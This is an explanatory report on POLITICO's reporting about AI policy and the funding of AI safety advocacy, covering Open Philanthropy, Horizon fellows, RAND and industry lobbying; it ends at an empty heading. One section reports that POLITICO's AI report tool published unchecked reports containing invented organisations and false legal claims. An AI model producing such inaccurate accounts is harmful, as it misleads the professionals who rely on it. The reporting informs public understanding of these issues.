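# POLITICO's reporting on AI policy and AI safety lobbying

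## What is POLITICO, and how does it cover AI policy?

POLITICO is a news organisation that reports on politics and government, mainly for people who work in or around them. Robert Allbritton, an American banker and media executive, founded it in 2007, and it is based in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington. Its reporters cover artificial intelligence (AI) much as they cover banking or energy, by following the bills, the officials who draft them, and the companies and donors who try to change them. Since 2023, much of that work has been about money, particularly who pays the researchers, advisers and campaign groups that shape AI rules in Washington, Brussels and London.

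### Owners, newsrooms and readers

Axel Springer, a Berlin publisher whose other titles include the German newspapers Bild and Welt and the American site Business Insider, bought POLITICO and the technology site Protocol in 2021 for about $1 billion. Axel Springer and POLITICO had set up a joint venture in 2014 for a European edition, and POLITICO Europe opened in Brussels the following year. The American and European newsrooms now share an owner but have their own websites and editors, and the European one also has offices in London, Berlin, Warsaw, Paris and Frankfurt. At the start of 2024, POLITICO employed about 1,100 people, roughly two thirds of them in North America.

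John Harris, a co-founder of POLITICO and its editor-in-chief, told staff in January 2026 that he would give up daily control of the newsroom. By that summer, Jonathan Greenberger was global editor-in-chief. *POLITICO's Messy Playbook* (Korach, 2026) describes the year before Harris's announcement as one of staff cuts and prominent departures.

Most articles on POLITICO's main websites, and many of its newsletters, are free. POLITICO Pro, a subscription service for people who need policy news for their jobs, adds more newsletters and working tools. For example, Pro subscribers received a full congressional schedule with the free congressional newsletter *Shutdown threat weighs on Senate lunches* (POLITICO, 2026). A larger share of the energy coverage is for subscribers only. POLITICO planned to have five energy newsletters in August 2026, four of them restricted to subscribers, according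 to *Politico’s strategy behind energy newsletters* (Roush, 2026).

Customers for these services include companies, their lawyers, and government agencies. In February 2025, Lee Zeldin, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, announced that the agency was ending its $458,919-a-year subscription to E&E News, POLITICO's energy and environment service. The conservative site The Western Journal repeated that figure in *Politico Site Folds a Year After Trump Admin Ended Taxpayer Funding*. Print advertising paid for most of POLITICO in its early years but had fallen to a low single-digit percentage of revenue by the time POLITICO stopped printing its newspaper after 19 years.

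This readership helps explain the kind of AI story POLITICO publishes. Congressional aides and company lobbyists already know roughly what a bill says. They want to know who wrote a particular clause, who paid for the advice behind it and who is about to object.

### Newsletters, podcast and summits

For several years POLITICO split its technology coverage among separate newsletters. Morning Tech was the technology team's morning briefing, and Katherine Long became its lead writer in October 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*. Steve Heuser, who had run POLITICO's magazine, designed Digital Future Daily to cover the next wave of technology, according to a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. Digital Bridge came from POLITICO's European operation, and POLITICO billed it as a weekly transatlantic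 newsletter for "global technology elites and political influencers".

In September 2026 POLITICO put much of this work under a new name, "Decoded by POLITICO". The project draws on nearly 50 journalists in Washington, Sacramento, London, Brussels and other capitals, according to *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026). Code & Counsel, a newsletter on lawsuits, investigations and enforcement, began as a preview inside Decoded and will become a separate product in early 2027. Everyone can read it at first, but readers will later need either POLITICO Pro or a separate subscription, according to *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter* (Roush, 2026). It is unclear whether Morning Tech, Digital Future Daily and Digital Bridge still appear under their old names alongside Decoded.

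The podcast survived the change. POLITICO Tech started in March 2020, with Steven Overly as host in recent years, and its guests have included OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft president Brad Smith. The same feed now carries The Decoded Podcast, and Pod Engine's directory page *POLITICO Tech* lists an episode from 19 October 2026. An older listing, Podstatus' *POLITICO Tech* (2025), stops at 18 December 2025, so the show may have paused before returning under the new name.

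POLITICO also holds events. It advertised its *AI & Tech Summit* (2025) for 16 September, with White House officials, members of Congress, regulators and industry leaders discussing subjects from microchips to energy projects. It is unclear whether there was a 2026 summit.

### A newsletter issue, and the dispute behind it

The Digital Future Daily of 18 December 2023 illustrates how these products work together. In its main item, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed a colleague, Brendan Bordelon, who had spent months investigating the funding of AI policy work in Washington. The interview gave readers a shorter, more opinionated version of a long article Bordelon had published that weekend. Brief items by other reporters followed, including one on a group of pro-cryptocurrency political committees that had raised $78 million for the 2024 elections and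 another on OpenAI's new framework for tracking catastrophic risks from its own models.

The interview also summarises a dispute that appears in nearly all of POLITICO's AI coverage. Some people want AI rules to deal with catastrophe first. They fear that advanced systems could cause deaths on a huge scale or even end humanity (an existential risk), and they believe governments must act before the evidence is complete because the damage would be irreversible. They favour rules aimed at frontier models, the most capable models at the time, and some of them favour licensing, under which a company needs government permission to develop or release such a model.

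Others want lawmakers to start with present-day harms, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Bordelon reported two arguments from this side. The first is that policy should rest on what people can observe, and the case for an AI apocalypse was largely philosophical in 2023. The second is that leading AI companies might welcome talk of distant disaster because it draws attention away from privacy, bias and copyright rules that would soon cost them money. Bordelon said one of the easy explanations was that the focus on catastrophe is "a deliberate distraction", but added that even critics thought most effective altruists were sincere. The two arguments are independent, because people's motives for raising a fear don't determine whether it is well founded.

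Another group wants few rules. Bordelon mentioned "effective accelerationists", who expect AI to transform the world for the better, and the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They objected to slowing AI down, and they cared about the fights over licensing, access to computing power and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Many working researchers, Bordelon added, expected people to muddle through with AI rather than see a catastrophe or a miracle, and that opinion attracted little money or attention.

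Events have since weakened the complaint about evidence. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, listed the news from a few days in September 2026: a second cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, an attempt by the Houthis to build ballistic missiles with help from Anthropic's AI, and a possible attempt, blocked by Anthropic, to make biological weapons. These events don't prove that AI could end humanity, but sceptics can no longer say that severe harm is purely theoretical.

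The disagreement over priorities remains. After the November 2026 US elections, Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, argued for stronger regulators, a comprehensive privacy law and access to company data for researchers. Politicians do not always fit into one camp. Marwick noted that Abdul El Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, had campaigned on both a public "AI dividend" and a federal agency to regulate frontier models.

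Much of the money on the catastrophic-risk side comes from people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk. Its main funder in this field is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy has old ties to two leading AI companies. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. These ties are the background to Bordelon's remark that the movement is closely associated with the top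 AI companies. They give critics a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, though no one can tell from a grant or a marriage alone what advice a grantee will give.

### POLITICO's own interests in AI

On 13 December 2023, five days before that newsletter went out, OpenAI and POLITICO's owner, Axel Springer, announced a deal that let ChatGPT give its users summaries of selected articles from POLITICO and other Axel Springer titles, including paywalled ones. The answers were to name the publication and link to the full text. OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023) adds that OpenAI would use the publisher's content to train its models and would support Axel Springer's own AI projects. The announcement gives no price, but Confino (2023) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* that OpenAI pays for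 the licence. Axel Springer had earlier blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI form content partnership for ChatGPT news* (2023).

Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, is enthusiastic about AI and told staff in June 2025 to use it in all areas of their work. He is also on friendly terms with several of the industry's leading figures. *Mathias Döpfner* (Rusbridger, 2026) describes the ceremony at which Axel Springer gave its annual award to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, after more than 120 employees protested. Earlier winners include Altman and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models.

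Inside POLITICO, the sharpest conflict over AI has been about the company's own use of it. The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at POLITICO and E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract obliges management to give 60 days' notice and to bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI that POLITICO uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight. The union said that two products broke these terms:

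- Live Summaries posted machine-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage.
- Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for Pro subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' articles.

The arbitrator heard the case on 11 July 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*) and ruled for the union on 26 November. The fullest public account of the ruling is a release from the winning side, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). According to the release, the arbitrator found that no editor had checked either product's output, that POLITICO left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected, and that the reports contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator also found that management had not given the notice or the chance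 to bargain that the contract required.

TokenRing's *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025) gives examples from the union's case: a report that described the lobbying aims of a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild", and a statement that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. It also records management's defence that the journalists' contract did not cover the report tool because engineers had built it outside the newsroom. The arbitrator rejected this argument.

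POLITICO's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and John Harris told staff in a statement that they respected the decision, but that the company had to adapt quickly and did not intend to be left behind (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). After months of negotiation, the union announced on 22 May 2026 that POLITICO would shut down the report tool and would not revive the summaries (NewsGuild, *VICTORY*). The case matters to readers of POLITICO's policy coverage because the faulty reports carried its brand and went to the professionals who pay most for accuracy. But it concerned how POLITICO produced its journalism, not what its reporters wrote about AI companies or AI laws.

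Sponsorship is another possible tie, though the documents contain little about it. The web page for the 2025 summit has a "Presented by" heading, so POLITICO evidently sought sponsors, but the text lists none. The December 2023 newsletter carried promotions only for POLITICO's own podcast and its Davos newsletter.

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these interests changed POLITICO's coverage of AI policy. The December 2023 issue did have one lapse, which was that its item on OpenAI's risk framework didn't mention the licensing deal, then less than a week old. But the item did little to favour OpenAI. It noted that the board had removed Altman a few weeks earlier over reported safety concerns, and the interview above it included the charge that talk of catastrophe served the top AI companies. One issue is not enough to settle the question either way. A better test would compare POLITICO's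 coverage of OpenAI and its competitors before and after the deal, and would need to include the stories that editors turned down, which outsiders rarely see.

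## What did POLITICO report about AI safety funding in Washington, and how did each side respond?

Brendan Bordelon began reporting on AI safety money on 13 October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government offices and think tanks. He reported that Open Philanthropy money was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, and presented them as part of a network that drew lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. POLITICO's Laurie Clarke had described a similar network in Britain a month earlier. Over the next five months, Bordelon wrote about the think tank RAND, the effective altruists who had moved to Washington, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit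 that campaigns for strict AI rules.

### The Horizon fellows

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a licensing plan with Josh Hawley, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and several federal departments. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

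Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had advised President Biden on technology and national security, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He had also been the first director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021.

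Bordelon also had an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to people who worked in a network of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted discretion because the draft was not final.

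Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests probably appealed to some applicants more than others, but it was not a test of belief.

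Two of the critics in Bordelon's reporting worried that Congress might focus on the wrong problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect present-day harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at an AI law, so a poor choice of subject would be hard to correct.

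The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Their complaint, unlike Raji's, would hold even if existential risk were the most important issue in AI policy.

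Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's current money came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still consulting for Open Philanthropy. Hiday said RAND's rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

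Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional technology fellows. In December 2023, Bordelon reported on fellows funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them.

### RAND and President Biden's executive order

In mid-December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. POLITICO had a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later summarised the story in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed, and POLITICO reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied "substantial" written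 drafts.

RAND contributed mainly to the order's fourth section, which contained the reporting requirements. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable models that could threaten security, had to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Anyone who owned a large computing cluster had to report it. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

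Hiday answered that RAND's job was to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). He described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher whom POLITICO interviewed, as quoted by the right-leaning site Liberty Nation, objected that a group becomes an "influence operation" when it is the first to propose key provisions instead of helping officials draft their own.

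### Effective altruists and the Buterin donation

In *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (30 December 2023), Bordelon described effective altruists in Washington as young, usually white and male, and fervent in a city used to modest requests. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult", and other sources mentioned a shared house and polyamorous relationships. These details have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Connell's more serious claim was that managers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to treat topics as catastrophic in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first such grant, in 2016. Several critics spoke anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to the movement. Their fear suggests that the funders had considerable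 power in a small field, but readers cannot check anonymous accounts.

The article included some defenses of the movement. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of effective altruists, said they were sincere and had recognized AI's importance early. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, noted that people had once derided its pandemic work as speculative. He argued that data on catastrophes is scarce because they haven't happened yet, and that this does not make the concern unfounded.

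In March 2024, Bordelon (2024) reported in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI a huge amount of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, in May 2021. FLI, which had started that year with $2.4 million, put the gift's final value at $665.8 million. Most of it went to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants, and to other organizations that manage assets. FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023, and its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, said the law capped its lobbying at $1 million a year. He called its efforts modest compared with the technology industry's campaign against regulation. FLI describes the donation as unconditional and says it helps guarantee the group's independence. The $665.8 million therefore reflects FLI's capacity to make grants over many years,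 not its spending on politics.

### Was the money paid, and did it change policy?

The payments are the best-supported part of the series. Open Philanthropy did not dispute the initial Horizon grant, RAND acknowledged receiving more than $15 million, CSET called Open Philanthropy its largest donor, and FLI supplied its own figures. It is less certain how much Open Philanthropy was still paying for Horizon's fellows by October 2023. Levine said the total since the first grant was "in flux".

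The evidence that the money changed policy is strongest for the executive order. A recording and an account of written drafts are much better evidence than a fellow's presence in an office. But they establish RAND's influence more firmly than Open Philanthropy's, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House and officials might have listened to them without the grants. Nobody has shown what the order would have contained without RAND's involvement.

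The evidence about Congress mostly concerns Horizon fellows' access. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation. But Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Bordelon did not identify any clause a Horizon fellow had written or any vote one had changed.

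The claim that the network "took over Washington" is therefore too strong, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Bordelon's own reporting. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when an FLI researcher pressed him to restrict open-source models, and he wondered why so few people were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition. Rounds, who had two outside-funded AI staffers, repeated the fear of AI-assisted biological war but refused to slow American companies significantly. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the movement was struggling to persuade officials because it asked for such enormous changes. That Congress did not pass the licensing plan, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The network was well placed and had at least one substantial success, but it did not control the government's AI policy.

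### Did it serve OpenAI and Anthropic?

The financial and personal ties went beyond Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. OpenAI and Asana shared a director, Adam D'Angelo. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Moskovitz moved the stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

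Raji and Levine disagreed about whether the proposed rules would have helped the two companies. Raji said licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine answered that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs specifically on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and could escape the requirements.

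Raji and Levine can both be right, because they have different competitors in mind. A start-up building a small medical model would benefit from a rule that exempts it, but one trying to match OpenAI's best model would also need a licence and would have less money than OpenAI for lawyers and safety tests. The result also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, how much compliance costs, and whether regulators treat newcomers fairly. Limits on open-source models raise another problem. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon that large companies threatened by free models benefit when people regard those models as extremely dangerous.

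OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on licensing. Bordelon reported that Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". Their disagreement weakens the idea that a single plan served both companies, although a company can benefit from a rule it has not requested.

### How readers received the stories

Effective altruists disagreed about the October article as soon as it appeared. Some thought Bordelon held the movement's defenders to a higher standard than its critics. They objected that he quoted Venkatasubramanian asking what the claims about catastrophe were based on, but did not describe the long literature written to answer that question. They also objected that he followed Levine's argument about frontier rules by saying that many experts disagreed, but gave little of those experts' reasoning.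 These are fair criticisms of the article's balance, though it did include long replies from the organisations involved.

Others in the movement thought investments, board seats and a marriage were legitimate subjects for a reporter. One suspected that Horizon's conduct was ordinary compared with how other companies and foundations court Congress, and asked for evidence either way. Another told fellow members to stop complaining about journalists and explain their case better to outsiders.

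Researchers concerned with present-day harms welcomed the scrutiny, but many of them were Bordelon's sources, so their approval is not independent confirmation. Some Democrats shared their priorities. Senator Cory Booker said he took existential risk seriously but was more concerned about the AI already sorting job applicants. Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat, called such risks science-fiction "distractions" that should not rank above bias, privacy and disinformation.

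Some outlets that repeated the story made it sound more sinister. Four days after the first article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the network was "covertly" wielding influence. Alstott had asked for secrecy, and Zwetsloot had declined to break down Horizon's funding. But Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants.

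### Use in Congress and the White House

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up a new AI Safety Institute. They asked NIST to award research money openly and complained that AI safety findings were "often self-referential", according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. Twelve days later, POLITICO's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) linked the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND.

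The lawmakers sent the letter shortly before Bordelon's story about the executive order appeared, and their announcement mentions neither RAND nor POLITICO, so the letter is poor evidence that his reporting prompted them to act. The letter does count against the idea of a takeover, because the Science Committee had its own Horizon fellow that autumn.

On 1 July 2024, Cruz wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that "critics" had raised reasonable concerns about AI fellows serving their funders. In a footnote, he cited Bordelon's October article in POLITICO (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz asked for the names and duties of staff hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside organisations lend employees to federal agencies. Three other agencies received similar letters, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on 9 July.

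The letter to Matheny followed on 13 September 2024, and the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) confirms that Cruz wrote it. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the executive order and identify its federal grants on AI and misinformation. Citing POLITICO, he also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is wrong because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz, not from AI companies.

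Raji had objected that attention to catastrophic risk was crowding out action on bias and misinformation. Cruz, by contrast, treated concern about those harms as a pretext for censorship, and he used the reporting on RAND's role to attack the whole order. The stories gave opponents of the order a common target, even when they wanted opposite policies.

The Washington Examiner later published documents about another adviser, Ben Buchanan. Matheny had brought him from CSET into the White House, where he helped shape AI policy, including limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic later supported. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to a think tank do not mean its donors dictated anyone's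 views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made similar arguments in 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to bend regulation to its own advantage, which he called "regulatory capture". In November he blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced that argument to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the groups working on existential risk and their donors. Sacks did not cite POLITICO in either account.

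Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap alone cannot show that donors caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that worried the billionaires. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

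By March 2026, Sacks had conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. He still called its preferred rules regulatory capture because he thought they would protect large companies from new ones, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. That year, *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the right-wing advocacy group the Bull Moose Project, repeated the charge about embedded fellows. In September, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) describes this and other attacks by Trump officials in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. A POLITICO poll at about that time still found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

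## How did POLITICO cover the AI companies' own lobbying and election spending?

Seven weeks after his first article on the Horizon fellows, Bordelon published another about AI fellows in Congress, this time ones whom AI companies were helping to pay. POLITICO later reported on an industry campaign against strict AI rules, super PAC spending in a New York primary, and a confidential bill that Anthropic had written for Congress. Its reporters therefore examined both sides' money, contrary to the complaint that they examined only one side's. There is some support for the narrower complaint that they described company money more gently.

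### Fellows paid partly by AI companies

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for six AI specialists working in the Senate. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors supplied the rest. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit that has funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, added the six in autumn 2023 as a "rapid response cohort". Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each received one. The others went to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and to the Senate Banking Committee.

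The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, which would leave Congress without specialists during the main debate on AI. He then asked friends, many of whom ran the companies, to contribute. Google and OpenAI had never given AAAS money before. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted on its behalf. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

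Bordelon had good evidence of how this programme began, because Mundie described it on the record, but much less evidence of what it achieved. As with Horizon, he showed that the fellows worked in important offices but did not identify any clause they had written. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight criticised both programmes on the same ground, comparing the AAAS arrangement to large banks paying the staff of the Banking Committee.

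The language differed more than the evidence did. Bordelon had tied Horizon's fellows to a "powerful influence network", and Fortune (2023) repeated the sentence. He wrote of an "apparent conflict" at AAAS and asked whether such programmes were closer to lobbying or to disinterested advice. He also gave a good deal of space to an innocent explanation, that Congress lacks technical staff. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and tight budgets have made it hard to hire experts since. An aide to Wyden called outside fellowships an essential way to recruit them.

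That shortage explains the demand for Horizon's fellows equally well. Some difference in tone was reasonable, since Open Philanthropy also funded RAND and CSET, while the companies paid for about a third of one small programme. But the five companies had a direct commercial interest in the rules Congress was considering, because they would have had to obey them, and that interest deserved language at least as strong.

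The two sources of money also overlapped, as Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start the programme. Bordelon described TechCongress as a cleaner model. The fellowship had begun with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but had taken no corporate funding for two years. Its founder, Travis Moore, said that fellows who understood technology helped Congress resist lobbyists. He had started it after working as a congressional aide, when he had to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could.

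Critics of both fellowships worried mainly about rules on biased or inaccurate AI. In May 2024, Bordelon wrote about companies that were working against rules on catastrophic risk.

### The 2024 campaign against strict safety rules

Bordelon's "In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand" described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They wanted lawmakers to see AI more as a business opportunity than an existential danger, and they argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Meta had a stake in the outcome because a licensing system could have made it difficult to release its open-source models.

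Bordelon's main example of the campaign's success was Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In 2023 Lieu said that cutting-edge AI left him "freaked out", and he called for regulation. By the time of the article he was co-chair of the House AI Task Force and wanted to know exactly what threat a law would address. He told POLITICO that fear of frontier models was not enough to justify legislation. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said that colleagues increasingly shared his doubts.

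The timing fits the claim that lobbying changed minds, but does not prove it. Lieu had already sounded noncommittal in December 2023, and any legislator could reasonably have asked his question without being lobbied. Todd Young offered another explanation. He said people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned more about the models, though lobbyists may have supplied some of that information.

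One effective altruist complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. The article gives that complaint little support, since Bordelon called the companies' campaign an "influence web", much the same term he had used for Open Philanthropy's network. His December 2023 portrait of effective altruists supports the complaint better. Another effective altruist was appalled by the lobbying but thought the article made a fair point that safety advocates had failed to explain the risks clearly enough to persuade lawmakers.

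A third reader argued that there were at least three factions. Companies with open models accused companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. People who wanted to pause AI development accused the closed-model companies of hypocrisy. Those companies therefore faced pressure from both groups, which fits Anthropic's later experience better than a simple contest between industry and safety advocates does.

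### Anthropic and the fight over state laws

Anthropic's position was already awkward in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave his account of the fight over the bill in a long post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the full post.

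Amodei wrote that he had spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He drafted alternative versions, wrote most of a letter proposing amendments, and tried to soften other companies' opposition. Anthropic then sent a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei called the governor, who vetoed the bill. Amodei recalled that one investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates attacked the company for weakening it. In his view, the advocates misjudged what could pass and helped create the polarised coalition against regulation that followed.

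This account comes from an interested party, who wrote it two years later to answer a critic. It is still useful for judging lobbying coverage because Amodei said that most of the work took place in private and that many private efforts lay behind each of his newspaper articles. A reporter who counted only public letters and registered lobbying would have missed much of that work.

In 2025 the debate turned to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, published by the news site Semafor, that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The lobbying irritated White House officials at a time when other AI companies wanted closer ties with the government. In a later statement, Anthropic said it had objected to only one amendment,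 a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It also pointed to its work with the White House on health care and education and to the former Trump officials on its advisory council.

The two accounts agree that Anthropic opposed the moratorium but differ on how much the rest of the relationship mattered. The quarrel grew that autumn, when David Sacks accused the company of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei later wrote that he had read economic theory on the subject while working on SB 1047 and had concluded that capture was real in some industries, but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made little sense. In his December post, he also attributed part of the government's hostility to Anthropic's willingness to fight preemption. By 2026 that record had earned the company a reputation as an ally of AI safety advocates, and two POLITICO stories that year raised questions about the value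 of that alliance.

### The New York primary

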